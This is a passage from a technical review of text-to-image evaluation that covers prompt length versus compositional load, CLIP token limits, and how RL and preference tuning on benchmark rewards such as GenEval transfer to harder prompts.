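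Length and load are closely correlated in this data, although the design was meant to separate them. The published variance inflation factors, which measure how much the predictors overlap, range from 2.8 to 3.5. With two predictors, that implies a correlation of 0.80 to 0.85 between length and load. The confidence intervals already account for this and are still fairly narrow. The interval for the effect of length on counting is −0.06 to 0.10. Length and load together explain only about 12% of the variation in counting accuracy, so other factors matter a lot, probably including which model drew the image.

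The study has other limits:

- Each model drew each prompt with one random seed, so there is no measure of how much the results would vary on a second try.
- The file names showed annotators the model's name and also the difficulty level. This probably did little harm to counts, but it could have influenced judgments of emotion or cohesiveness.
- Four of the six models (Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Cascade, DALL-E 3 and Flux.1-dev) date from 2023 or 2024. On prompts that combined all the skills, Stable Cascade got less than 1% of spatial relations right, and a score that low can't fall much further as load rises.
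- The newest model, Gemini 3.1 Flash, is missing from the results across all skill combinations because of content filters and budget limits.

The study's method also gives reason to expect a small effect of length. When a prompt was too long for a model's text encoder, the researchers encoded it with SD-Embed, a tool for long prompts. This was sensible for studying load, but it removed the most direct way that length can cause failures.

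### Did the long versions add constraints?

Mohamed Serouis and Jaramillo Duque also analysed more than 2,000 TIIF-Bench prompts. In over 90% of the pairs of short and long prompts, they found that the long version added content as well as words. In their example, the short prompt describes a cup to the left of a pig. The long version describes the cup as "a simple vessel of ceramic or maybe porcelain", the pig as a silent observer and the whole scene as still and quiet. They counted added textures, atmosphere and context as extra constraints.

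They are right that these pairs don't isolate length, since asking for a ceramic cup is more specific than asking for a cup. The birds and fish pair also changes more than length. In the long version the birds "vastly outnumber" the fish, which may be easier to draw convincingly than a small majority.

But the 90% figure depends on a broad definition of a rule. By the formula for compositional load, the cup and the pig have a load of 3 in both versions (two instances and one spatial constraint), because the formula has no term for materials or mood. TIIF-Bench's questions don't test the added details either. If the additions were a serious burden, most models should have done worse on the long versions, but they didn't. Adding description to objects already in the scene seems to be much less harmful than adding objects.

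Other sets add content on purpose. *UniGenBench++* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides short and long forms of 600 prompts, and the long forms tend to have more attributes for the judge to check. A lower score on the long forms could come from the length, the added attributes or both.

### Written text

Length seems to matter more when the image has to contain writing. Text is the only skill in the Imag-Eval regression that got significantly worse with both load and length. In TIIF-Bench, Stable Diffusion 3.5's text score fell from 72 on short prompts to 50 on long ones, and Stable Diffusion 3's fell from 58 to 27. Wei and colleagues think these models have trouble picking out the words to write from the surrounding description. Flux.1-dev's score rose from 43 to 59, so not all image generators have this weakness.

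In *TextInVision*, Fallah, Patel and colleagues varied the prompt and the required text independently across more than 50,000 prompts. A simple prompt asks for a paper with a certain word written on it. A complex one puts the word on the cars of a roller coaster at a sunny theme park, with excited riders waving their hands. The seven models they tested made clearly more spelling errors with complex prompts, even when they had to write only one word. Complex prompts are longer and contain more to draw, so this comparison can't separate the effect of length from the effect of added content. It does show that a model's spelling in a simple image doesn't reliably predict its spelling in a busy scene.

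CLIP score, a general measure of how well an image fits its prompt, would not have revealed the problem. On the complex prompts, the seven models all scored between 0.330 and 0.345, although their error rates differed widely.

### How an encoder loses the end of a prompt

CLIP, the model that GenEval's judge uses to recognise colours, also supplies the text encoder for many image models. *Long-CLIP* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains why this encoder has a length limit. The encoder splits a prompt into tokens and adds a learned vector to each one to mark its position. CLIP has only 77 of these position vectors, so longer prompts are usually cut off after the 77th token. If "the umbrella is red" comes after the cut, an image model that relies on this encoder never receives the instruction and can draw a red umbrella only by chance.

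CLIP's useful range may be much shorter than 77 tokens. Zhang and colleagues gave CLIP longer and longer openings of detailed captions and measured how often it found the matching image among 200 city scenes. Beyond about 20 tokens, extra text helped very little. They attribute this to CLIP's training captions, which were mostly short and so left the later position vectors poorly trained. A version of CLIP they retrained on long captions kept improving as more text was added, which shows that the later parts of the captions did contain useful information.

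*CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) reports that CLIP favours early tokens and sentences that summarise the scene. Even models retrained with the Long-CLIP method did significantly worse when the researchers removed or moved the opening summary. A constraint can therefore lose influence because of its position in the prompt, even when the prompt is within the encoder's length limit.

This affects newer image models less. Flux.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 add a T5 encoder, which accepts up to 512 tokens, and Qwen-Image uses a multimodal language model as its encoder.

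### Most test prompts are too short to reveal the limit

Typical evaluation prompts are far shorter than 77 tokens. *LongT2IBench* (Yang, Gu and colleagues) compares the average prompt lengths of several common sets for testing how well images match text, and *DetailMaster* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does the same for others. *LongT2IBench* appears to count words, while *DetailMaster* counts tokens, and a text usually has somewhat more tokens than words.

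| Evaluation set | Average prompt length |
|---|---|
| TIFA | 10.5 words |
| EvalMuse-40K | 10.7 words |
| GenAI-Bench | 12.6 words |
| T2I-CompBench | 12.7 tokens |
| ImageReward | 21.8 words |
| Q-Eval-100K | 35.3 words |
| LongT2IBench | 82.1 words |
| DPG-Bench | 83.9 tokens |
| DetailMaster | 284.9 tokens |

A model could do well on most of these sets and still ignore everything after the first few sentences of a detailed description. GenEval 2 would not expose the problem either, because even its ten-atom prompts are short. Sets with many constraints and sets with long prompts test partly different weaknesses.

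### What happens on very long prompts

DetailMaster's 4,116 prompts are long and contain about 18 constraints each. Jiao and colleagues started from detailed captions of real photographs, used AI models to extract further attributes, positions and relationships from the images, and had a language model add them to the captions. If the constraints were spread evenly through an average prompt, an encoder with a 77-token limit would process about five of them.

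GPT Image-1 was the best of the 19 models in the main comparison on most measures. It got 59% of object attributes, 54% of positions and 63% of relationships right, but at least 97% of backgrounds, lighting and styles. Nano Banana 2, which Google released in February 2026, did no better on the harder categories, getting 58% of attributes, 46% of positions and 62% of relationships right.

These scores depend heavily on the judge. The scoring program gives no credit for an object's attributes unless both an AI model and a separate detector find the object. For the objects they found, GPT Image-1 got 92% of attributes right, so about a third of the attributes must have failed because the object was missing or the judge overlooked it. When Jiao and colleagues replaced the AI model in the judge with a more lenient one, the same images scored 73% on object attributes instead of 59%, but the ranking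 of the models stayed much the same.

Accuracy on DetailMaster fell as prompts grew from under 250 tokens to over 400, including for models with modern encoders. Human annotators found a similar decline in LongT2IBench, where the share of objects, attributes and relations that matched the image fell steadily as prompts grew from 30–50 words to more than 110. Neither result isolates the effect of length. Longer DetailMaster prompts are longer largely because they contain more details, and the same is probably true of most long descriptions.

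*IGenBench* (2026), a set of 600 prompts for infographics, measured the length of the data to be drawn separately from the length of the layout description. Accuracy correlated more strongly with the length of the data (−0.56) than with the length of the layout description (−0.40). This fits the view that extra content lowers accuracy more than extra words do, because each added number is another thing to draw correctly. The models also differed widely in how sensitive they were to total prompt length, with a correlation of −0.55 for GPT-Image-1.5 and −0.20 for Nano Banana Pro.

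### Reading more text and training on more text

Jiao and colleagues provide the best evidence that length has an effect of its own. They kept the test prompts the same and changed how much of them the model could read. They added a T5 encoder to Stable Diffusion XL and trained only the part that connects the two. They limited prompts to either 77 or 512 tokens, and trained on either long, detailed captions or versions shortened to at most 30 tokens. The table gives the accuracy of the four resulting models on DetailMaster.

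| Prompt limit | Training captions | Object attributes | Positions | Relationships | Background | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77 tokens | Short | 24.4% | 9.4% | 8.4% | 29.3% | 46.6% |
| 512 tokens | Short | 25.4% | 10.5% | 10.1% | 34.8% | 66.2% |
| 77 tokens | Long | 27.4% | 10.9% | 10.7% | 33.7% | 53.7% |
| 512 tokens | Long | 30.5% | 12.5% | 13.1% | 37.5% | 70.0% |

Raising the limit improved every measure in the table under both kinds of training. The number of constraints stayed the same, so the improvement must come from processing more of the prompt. Style scores rose the most, by 16 to 20 points. Scores for attributes, positions and relationships rose by only one to three points, because the model must also be able to carry out the instructions it processes, and the underlying image model did not change.

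Jiao and colleagues conclude that training on long captions matters more than a higher limit. Their numbers support this only weakly. The model trained on long captions with the low limit beat the one trained on short captions with the high limit on six of their eight measures, but three of those leads were about half a point or less, and it lost by 12.5 points on style. The two changes seem to reinforce each other. For object attributes, the higher limit alone added 1.0 point and long captions alone added 3.1, while both together added 6.1.

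Long captions also contain more details than short ones, so long-prompt training changes the content of the training data as well as its length. On T2I-CompBench, whose prompts average 13 tokens and fit within either limit, training on long captions raised the 77-token model's colour score from 0.57 to 0.61 and its texture score from 0.52 to 0.54. This suggests that part of the benefit comes from the added detail, which apparently taught the model to match attributes to objects better even when the prompt was short.

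## Image models trained on GenEval's reward and tested on harder prompts

GenEval's detector scores images automatically, so developers can use it as a training reward as well as a test. The best-documented example is the Flow-GRPO training method. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and raised the model's GenEval score from 63% to 95%. *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (Wang and Ying, 2026) tested the model on GenEval 2 before and after the same training, and its score rose only from 18.0 to 23.5 out of 100.

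### How Flow-GRPO works

Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium starts from random noise and turns it into an image over a series of steps. Normally the prompt and the starting noise fully determine the result. During training, Flow-GRPO adds fresh noise at each step, which lets the model try variations and lets the researchers calculate how probable each step was. Training then repeats four operations:

1. Generate a group of images for one prompt. The released model used groups of 24.
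2. Score each image with the reward.
3. Subtract the group's average score from each image's score and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the image's advantage.
4. Make the steps that led to images with a positive advantage more probable, and the steps that led to images with a negative advantage less probable.

A cap limits the size of each update, and a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.

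For counting prompts, the reward is 1 minus the counting error as a fraction of the requested number. Suppose the prompt asks for four handbags and a group of four images shows 4, 3, 3 and 2. The rewards are 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5, and the advantages are about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training pushes the model towards the image with four handbags and away from the one with two. If all the images showed three handbags, the model would learn nothing from the group. For colours and positions, part of the reward is for the right number of objects and the rest is for the right colour or position.

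Liu and colleagues generated the training prompts with GenEval's scripts and removed any that matched a test prompt, even with the objects in a different order. They used more prompts from the categories the model was bad at, with seven position prompts for every five counting prompts and none for single objects. The model therefore hadn't seen the test prompts in training, but training and testing used the same templates, objects and judge.

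Later work has raised GenEval scores closer to the maximum. *PromptRL* (2026) reports 97%. *STAR* (2026) still uses GenEval's templates for training and GenEval's scoring program for the reward.

### What the model learned from GenEval

Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, examined how much of the GenEval gain was new ability. For each test prompt, they generated 32 images with the model before RL training and 32 with the released Flow-GRPO model. They required exact object counts, which GenEval does not always do, so their scores of 51% before training and 91% after are lower than under GenEval's own scoring.

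The untrained model produced at least one correct image in 32 attempts for 347 of the 353 prompts about single objects, two objects, counts and colours. Training made these successes more frequent, which Zhang and Liu call sharpening. One image from the trained model was about as likely to be correct as the best of 4 to 10 images from the untrained one.

On prompts about position, by contrast, the untrained model got 16% of images right and never succeeded on 31 of the 100 prompts, including "a cup left of an umbrella". The trained model got 94% right, and 93% on those 31 prompts. When the untrained model drew both objects for one of the 31, it arranged them correctly 5% of the time, compared with 98% for the trained model. Zhang and Liu call this unlocking, because even 128 attempts by the untrained model could not match a single image from the trained one.

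Position prompts account for 35% of the total gain. Using the reward's own judge to pick the best of eight images from the model before this training would have achieved nine tenths of the other 65%. So the training did teach the model something about layout, although some of the gain may come from learning to leave a gap between the two objects, which GenEval's detector also requires.

### The same training on GenEval 2

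Wang and Ying scored GenEval 2 with the geometric mean from Soft-TIFA, using Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge. They also tested three other ways of training on GenEval's reward. One was GRPO-Guard, a variant of Flow-GRPO that Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) designed to protect image quality. The other two, DiffusionNFT and AWM, work without guidance (a setting that exaggerates the prompt's influence on each step).

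| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Guidance | GenEval | GenEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | On | 63 | 18.0 |
| Flow-GRPO | On | 95 | 23.5 |
| GRPO-Guard | On | 95 | 24.0 |
| Untrained | Off | 23 | 10.0 |
| DiffusionNFT | Off | 95 | 18.3 |
| AWM | Off | 90 | 20.4 |

All four methods improved scores on GenEval 2. DiffusionNFT and AWM had the largest relative gains, roughly doubling the unguided model's score. But turning on guidance raises the untrained model's score to 18.0, so much of their gain was available without training.

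A rough calculation, not Wang and Ying's own, estimates how much the GenEval 2 score would rise if the gain on GenEval carried over fully. GenEval's overall score weights its six categories equally, and the categories average 2.33 atoms. If atoms fail independently, a score of 63% implies that the untrained model gets 0.63^(1/2.33), or 82%, of atoms right, and a score of 95% implies 98% for the trained model. GenEval 2 prompts average 6.5 atoms, so raising these rates to the power of 6.5 predicts a rise from about 28 to 87. The measured rise was from 18.0 to 23.5, so the prediction is 10 points too high before training and more than 60 points too high after it.

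The mismatch before training makes little difference. On GenEval, training eliminated about 88% of the implied atom failures. If it had eliminated the same share on GenEval 2, the score would have risen from the measured 18.0 to about 83.

This calculation treats the two sets as if they differed only in the number of atoms, but there are other differences:

- **Judges.** The 95% comes from the detector that supplied the training reward, so it may flatter the trained model. A vision-language model scored GenEval 2.
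- **Vocabulary.** GenEval 2 has a wider vocabulary and higher counts.
- **Scoring.** The geometric mean tends to be higher than the share of fully correct images, so it is unlikely to be the reason the trained model scored so low.

Wang and Ying's results by atomicity make short and long prompts easier to compare, because the judge is the same for both and the vocabulary is similar. All four methods clearly improved scores on prompts with 3 or 4 atoms, the upper end of GenEval's range, but hardly changed them on prompts with 9 or 10 atoms.

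This contrast may partly reflect the scoring, since an image counts as fully correct only if it gets every atom right. If accuracy per atom on the longest prompts rose from 0.65 to 0.70, the share of fully correct images would rise by less than two points. Training could therefore have modestly improved accuracy on each atom despite the flat result, and comparing per-atom accuracy before and after training could detect this.

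### New objects and longer prompts

Unfamiliar objects are probably not the main obstacle. *dFlowGRPO* (Wan, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) adapted Flow-GRPO to FUDOKI, a model that builds images from discrete tokens, and raised its GenEval score from 61% to 93%. A version trained on only 60 of GenEval's 80 object categories also improved on prompts made from the other 20. Its score on those prompts rose from 56% to 77%, and its position score from 32% to 71%.

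Zhang and Liu ran a similar experiment on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and found that layout skills transferred to unseen objects more slowly. Training on up to 26,000 images helped about as much as one extra attempt per prompt. After 44,000 to 78,000 images, the model began to solve position prompts it had never solved before, first with objects from the training set and later with held-out objects.

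Wan and colleagues also tested their GenEval-trained model on two outside prompt sets. On T2I-CompBench++, all seven category scores rose.

| T2I-CompBench++ category | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Shape | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Texture | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Position | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Position in depth | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Other relations | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Number | 0.38 | 0.44 |

On DPG-Bench, the overall score went from 77.95 to 77.86. The untrained model scored 22 points below the maximum, so a ceiling effect cannot explain the lack of improvement.

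Wan and colleagues suggest that the DPG-Bench prompts are longer and more complex than the training prompts, while several T2I-CompBench++ categories resemble GenEval. DPG-Bench prompts are several times as long as those in the original T2I-CompBench. The resemblance can't fully explain the gains, because GenEval has no prompts about shape or texture and scores for those rose too. Training on short prompts seems to have helped with other short prompts, including some with unfamiliar attributes, but not with long ones. The two benchmarks use different judges, so this is weaker evidence than a test that changes only prompt length.

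### Choosing the best of many images

Best-of-N sampling generates N images and keeps the one that a judge scores highest. Wang and Ying generated 128 images for each GenEval 2 prompt and calculated the average best score for different values of N.

| N | Untrained | Flow-GRPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.0 | 23.5 | +5.5 |
| 4 | 33.7 | 37.3 | +3.6 |
| 8 | 41.9 | 44.1 | +2.2 |
| 16 | 49.8 | 50.7 | +0.9 |
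| 32 | 56.8 | 56.6 | −0.2 |
| 64 | 63.0 | 61.9 | −1.1 |
| 128 | 68.5 | 66.6 | −1.9 |

The trained model's lead shrinks as N grows, and the untrained model pulls ahead at around 32 images. The other three methods also end up 2.5 to 4.5 points below their untrained counterparts at N = 128.

Training can raise a model's average score but lower the best score it can be expected to reach across several images. Suppose an untrained model scores 10 on 90% of its images and 90 on the other 10%, for an average of 18, while a trained model scores 30 every time. With one image per prompt, the trained model averages 12 points higher. With three images, the untrained model has a 27% chance of producing at least one that scores 90, so its expected best score is 31.7. With eight images, its expected best score is 55.6, while the trained model's is still 30.

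Wang and Ying express this with quantiles. Let Q(u) be the score at quantile u, so that Q(0.9) is the score that 90% of a model's images do not exceed. Let ΔQ(u) be the trained model's Q(u) minus the untrained model's, averaged over prompts. The trained model's advantage with N images is then

A(N) = ∫₀¹ ΔQ(u) × N × u^(N−1) du.

The chance that all N images fall below quantile u is u^N. The weight N × u^(N−1) is the derivative of this, which gives the probability density of the best image's quantile. With one image, every quantile has equal weight, but with 128, the best image lies on average at quantile 128/129, or 0.992, so the top few per cent carry almost all the weight.

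In the example, ΔQ is +20 below quantile 0.9 and −60 above it. The formula gives A(N) = 20 × 0.9^N − 60 × (1 − 0.9^N), which is +12 for one image and −25.6 for eight. Wang and Ying found a milder form of this pattern on GenEval 2, where training raised the scores of typical images and lowered the scores of the best ones.

The reversal is small, and few people generate 128 images for one prompt, so the comparison at small N is better evidence of how well the gain carried over. On GenEval, Zhang and Liu found that the untrained model needs 31 attempts to match one image from the trained model. On GenEval 2, the untrained model's best of four images scores 33.7, compared with 23.5 for one image from the trained model. The scoring rules differ, but on the harder prompts a few extra attempts and a good judge help more than this training does.

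Wang and Ying ruled out several simple explanations for the reversal. It also appeared when InternVL3.5 replaced Qwen3-VL as the judge, and when one model chose the images and another scored them. Stopping training earlier did not prevent it. A Flow-GRPO model whose training they stopped at 88% on GenEval fell behind the untrained model at only four images.

Loss of variety probably contributes. Flow-GRPO reduced the average LPIPS score, a standard measure of how different two images look, from 0.70 to 0.58 for images generated from the same prompt. *APT* (2026) also notes that reinforcement learning substantially reduced variety in two other image models. But variety alone does not determine the best score, since one of Wang and Ying's own models was less varied than the untrained model and still beat it at N = 128.

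The same reversal occurred in two other experiments, one with a different model and one with a different prompt set. BAGEL, which handles both text and images, rose from 74% to 85% on GenEval after training with a related method called UniGRPO. On GenEval 2, its score for a single image improved, but its best-of-64 score fell from 71.7 to 68.9. On ConceptMix, Flow-GRPO raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score for a single image from 41.1 to 45.5 but lowered its best-of-128 score from 85.4 to 82.3.

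### Rewarding the best images during training

Wang and Ying's remedy, Quantile Utility Policy Optimization (QUPO), changes only the third step of Flow-GRPO, which calculates each image's advantage. For each subset size from 1 to 16, QUPO measures how much higher the best score is, on average, in subsets of the group that include the image than in subsets that leave it out. It then takes a weighted sum of these differences. An image that beats nearly all the others therefore gets much more credit than one slightly above average.

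Wang and Ying compared QUPO with a Flow-GRPO model that they trained for the same number of steps.

| Model | GenEval | GenEval 2, one image | GenEval 2, best of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 63 | 18.0 | 68.5 |
| Flow-GRPO, same training budget | 91 | 21.9 | 64.7 |
| QUPO | 88 | 22.9 | 70.0 |

QUPO scores three points lower than Flow-GRPO on GenEval but higher on both GenEval 2 measures, so GenEval ranks the two trained models in the wrong order for harder prompts.

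QUPO mainly keeps training from lowering the best score among many images. Its best-of-128 score is 1.5 points above the untrained model's on GenEval 2 and only 0.2 points above it on ConceptMix. On BAGEL, it matches the untrained model at 64 images. With a single image per prompt, QUPO scores about five points above the untrained model on GenEval 2, far less than it would if the gain on GenEval fully carried over.

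### Two settings where the gains held up better

Wang and Ying repeated the Best-of-N test on models trained with other rewards. The first was a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium that Liu and colleagues had trained to render text, using prompts for a sign with certain words on it. The reward was the share of characters the model got right, which rose from 59% to 92% on similar test prompts.

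Wang and Ying tested models trained this way on 800 harder prompts from *TextInVision*. The required texts were about twice as long as in training, and 90% of the prompts placed them in complex scenes or on awkward surfaces. The trained models outscored the untrained one at every N up to 128, though their lead shrank as scores approached the maximum. The gains carried over better than on GenEval 2. One possible reason is that spelling is much the same task on a plain sign as in a busy scene. The score also gives partial credit for each character and does not check whether the rest of the scene is right.

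The second reward was PickScore, which predicts human preferences. Wang and Ying tested the models trained on it with a different prompt set and a different preference model, HPSv2. The trained models kept a roughly constant lead as N grew. This is good evidence that the gain was not specific to PickScore or its prompts, although HPSv2 does not check individual constraints.

### The cost in image quality

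A model can also increase its GenEval reward while getting worse at things the detector doesn't measure, such as lighting and detail. Liu and colleagues found that image quality was essentially unchanged on DrawBench, a varied set of prompts. They trained with the penalty for moving away from the starting model, which they found necessary to protect quality and variety.

Wang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO, without the penalty, until it reached 94% on GenEval. They then used three automatic quality measures to score the images it generated from ordinary prompts.

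| Model | GenEval | HPSv2 | ImageReward | UnifiedReward | Average, untrained = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 63% | 0.293 | 1.06 | 3.31 | 1.00 |
| Flow-GRPO, no penalty | 94% | 0.236 | 0.85 | 3.05 | 0.84 |
| GRPO-Guard, no penalty | 95% | 0.254 | 0.87 | 3.22 | 0.89 |

GRPO-Guard traces part of the damage to the cap on updates. The cap should keep the ratio of a step's probability under the new version of the model to its probability under the old version close to 1. In image models of this kind, the ratio tends to fall below 1, so the upper limit almost never applies to the images that training favours. GRPO-Guard recentres the ratio and balances the updates across steps. Human raters who compared 100 pairs of images clearly preferred GRPO-Guard's images, both for quality and overall.

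GRPO-Guard recovers only about a third of the lost quality here, and it did little to help the gains from training transfer to harder prompts. In Wang and Ying's tests on GenEval 2, it scored half a point higher than Flow-GRPO with a single image per prompt and two points lower with the best of 128.

The prompt "a purple bear" in Zhang and Liu's study shows both the benefit and the drawback of the penalty. The untrained model draws a toy, which the detector labels a teddy bear and marks wrong. The model trained with the penalty still draws the toy. A model trained without it draws the kind of bear the detector accepts, but always in the same pale style. Drawing that bear raises the reward, although many people would have been happy with the toy.

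### Training on GenEval 2's own templates

Developers now train on GenEval 2's format as well. Ping, Zhou and colleagues (*Flow-DPPO*, 2026) generated 20,000 training prompts from its template, used its score as the reward and tested the trained models on the 800 official prompts. Their own method, Flow-DPPO, replaces the cap on updates with a direct measure of how much the model has changed. The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after training on this reward alone, including two preference scores on ordinary prompts.

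| Training method | GenEval 2 | PickScore, ordinary prompts | HPSv2, ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4 | 19.99 | 0.210 |
| Flow-GRPO | 56.6 | 19.33 | 0.206 |
| DiffusionNFT | 64.5 | 20.24 | 0.239 |
| Flow-DPPO | 78.9 | 20.45 | 0.253 |
| GRPO-Guard | 85.8 | 19.94 | 0.214 |

Before training on GenEval's reward, the model scored 12.4, lower than the 18.0 Wang and Ying reported for the same model, probably because the generation settings differed. That difference is as large as the gain from training, so scores from separate studies are hard to compare.

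The gains in this table are too large for such differences to matter. Flow-GRPO added 5.5 points on GenEval 2 when the training prompts came from GenEval and 44 points when they came from GenEval 2's template. If the judge is right, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium was capable of drawing far more of these prompts correctly than it did after training on short prompts.

The judge may be wrong, however. The same score was used for both the training reward and the test results, as with GenEval. Every trained model in the table scores above Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (44.6) and Qwen-Image (33.8), but a few days of training could not plausibly have made Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium better than both at following complex prompts in general. A score of 85.8 shows that the model scores well with one judge on new combinations of 40 objects, 18 attributes, 9 relations and the numbers two to seven. Soft-TIFA already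 overstates the share of fully correct images, and it may overstate it more for a model trained to raise the score.

On ordinary prompts, both preference scores fell slightly with Flow-GRPO and rose with Flow-DPPO. On another model, FLUX.2-klein, GRPO-Guard raised the GenEval 2 score from 25.4 to 82.8, but the HPSv2 score on ordinary prompts fell from 0.230 to 0.167. When Ping and colleagues added CLIP and the two preference scores to the reward, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium reached only between 39.9 and 51.6 on GenEval 2, but its preference scores on ordinary prompts rose with every method.

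Other papers train in the same way as Ping and colleagues. *UniEvo-VL*, by Wu and colleagues, builds 50,000 training prompts for GenEval 2, and *CAST* (2026) uses GenEval 2's scoring method and judge in training. *CAST* also reports that some of the test is already too easy. Even before this training, FLUX.2-dev averaged at least 95 out of 100 on 150 of the 800 prompts, and Qwen-Image-2512 did so on 93. *CAST* therefore adds a separate score for 50 hard prompts. It takes the prompts on which FLUX.2-dev's results varied most, then selects those with the lowest average scores. These prompts leave more room for improvement, but they reflect one model's weaknesses and keep the same template and judge.

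A stronger test of models trained on GenEval 2's template would use human annotators and prompts from another source, such as ConceptMix. Ping and colleagues' scores on ordinary prompts are not a substitute, because they do not measure each constraint separately.

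## Image models tuned on human preferences

Preference tuning depends on which of two whole images people liked better, rather than on specific constraints, as GenEval's reward does. Researchers usually evaluate the tuned model with reward models trained on the same kind of choice. On tests that check constraints separately, tuning on general preferences usually improves scores for colours and textures but has little effect on those for positions. One method raised every preference score but slightly lowered the GenEval score. Preference pairs built around composition have produced larger gains, though they sometimes made counting worse.

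### How Diffusion-DPO works

DPO compares how probable two outputs are under the model. A language model can calculate the probability of a text directly. A diffusion model can reach the same image through countless sequences of denoising steps, and adding up all their probabilities is infeasible. Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace and colleagues published in 2024, gets around this by using the model's errors in predicting noise. Kim, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision*, give the full derivation. In practice, training repeats four operations:

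1. Take a preferred and a rejected image for the same prompt and add random noise to both.
2. Have the model in training and a frozen copy of the starting model predict the noise in each image.
3. For each image, subtract the frozen copy's squared error from the trained model's. Call the result d_w for the preferred image and d_l for the rejected one.
4. Adjust the model to reduce the loss −log σ(−β(d_w − d_l)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) and β is a constant.

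The loss falls when the model gets better at denoising the preferred image relative to the rejected one. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *Linear-DPO* that each update amounts to fine-tuning the model towards the preferred image and away from the rejected one.

The loss depends only on the difference between d_w and d_l. Suppose both errors start at 0.10. Training could lower the preferred image's error to 0.09 and raise the rejected one's to 0.11, or it could raise them to 0.11 and 0.13. The loss is the same in both cases, but in the second the model has become worse at producing the image people preferred. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Diffusion-SDPO* that both errors tended to rise when they trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 this way. Their remedy, SDPO, shrinks the push away from the rejected image whenever that push would increase the error on the preferred one.

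### What the preference pairs record

Most of this work trains on Pick-a-Pic, an open dataset of users' choices between two generated images. *ToPO* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the second version, which has 851,293 pairs for 58,960 prompts, excluding ties. Each pair records which image the user preferred, but not why.

Xu and colleagues give the example of a prompt for a robot with a black visor and the number 42 on its chest. One of two images may win because its number is legible, but the images also differ in pose, lighting and background, which the prompt doesn't mention. Diffusion-DPO spreads the credit for the win evenly over the whole image and all the denoising steps. The model can learn to write the number only if legible numbers win often enough to stand out from the other features users liked.

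### The usual evaluation

Xu and colleagues run a typical set of tests, generating images for 500 Pick-a-Pic prompts, 1,632 prompts from PartiPrompts and 3,200 from the collection behind HPSv2. Five models then score the images: three reward models (PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward), CLIP, and an aesthetic scorer that rates an image's looks without using the prompt.

PickScore was trained on Pick-a-Pic, so the tuning data, the test prompts and the judge can all come from one source. The gains also hold on the other prompt sets and reward models, which make the test more independent. Diffusion-DPO raised the ImageReward score of Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) by 0.19 on Pick-a-Pic prompts, 0.28 on PartiPrompts and 0.19 on the HPSv2 prompts. Wang and Ying also used a different prompt set and reward model, and found that preference gains persisted under Best-of-N.

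Many of the prompts are short and ask for little. *Refining Alignment Framework for Diffusion Models with Intermediate-Step Preference Ranking* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes five Pick-a-Pic prompts as complex, but they have only 5 to 11 words and include "A panda riding a motorcycle" and "Fantasy castle on a hilltop". Pick-a-Pic also has longer prompts, such as a 32-word one for a Shiba Inu puppy, but most of the details in that prompt concern the dog's appearance, the art style and the framing. The HPSv2 prompts come in four styles (photos, anime, paintings and concept art), which vary the look of the image more than the number of constraints. PartiPrompts is more varied, ranging from single words to long descriptions.

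Prompt length matters less here than the scoring. A reward model gives the whole image one score, so a high average doesn't show whether the images followed a particular instruction, such as putting a panda on a motorcycle. Fu and colleagues' results suggest that reward scores reflect how an image looks more than how well it fits the prompt. They compared images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 before and after Diffusion-DPO on the HPSv2 prompts. The tuned model's image had the higher PickScore 76% of the time and the higher aesthetic score 67% of the time, but it had the higher CLIP score, which estimates how well an image matches its prompt, only 57.5% of the time. CLIP is a crude measure of compliance, so tests that check each constraint separately are better evidence.

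### Preference scores beside compositional scores

Xu and colleagues also tested the same models on GenEval and T2I-CompBench. The first three score columns below are for the 500 Pick-a-Pic prompts. InPO and MaPO are successors to Diffusion-DPO, and ToPO is Xu and colleagues' own method. "Preferred images only" means ordinary fine-tuning on the winning image from each pair.

| Model | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward | GenEval | T2I-CompBench |
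|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL, untuned | 21.87 | 0.287 | 0.74 | 57.8 | 45.3 |
| Preferred images only | 21.48 | 0.283 | 0.65 | 54.6 | 44.4 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 22.26 | 0.301 | 0.93 | 59.2 | 49.7 |
| InPO | 22.21 | 0.304 | 0.96 | 58.3 | 47.3 |
| MaPO | 21.95 | 0.296 | 0.87 | 56.9 | 46.9 |
| ToPO | 22.27 | 0.314 | 1.03 | 61.7 | 49.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, untuned | 20.54 | 0.247 | 0.07 | 43.8 | 33.9 |
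| Preferred images only | 21.18 | 0.282 | 0.64 | 48.8 | 38.7 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 20.95 | 0.259 | 0.25 | 45.9 | 35.2 |
| InPO | 21.41 | 0.287 | 0.75 | 49.3 | 39.8 |
| ToPO | 21.54 | 0.290 | 0.81 | 50.9 | 41.2 |

On SDXL, all four preference methods raised all three preference scores and increased the T2I-CompBench average by 1.6 to 4.4 points. On GenEval, the changes ranged from −1.0 to +3.9 points. Each GenEval score uses four images for each of 553 prompts, so a difference of one or two points could be chance, and only ToPO's gain is clearly larger than that.

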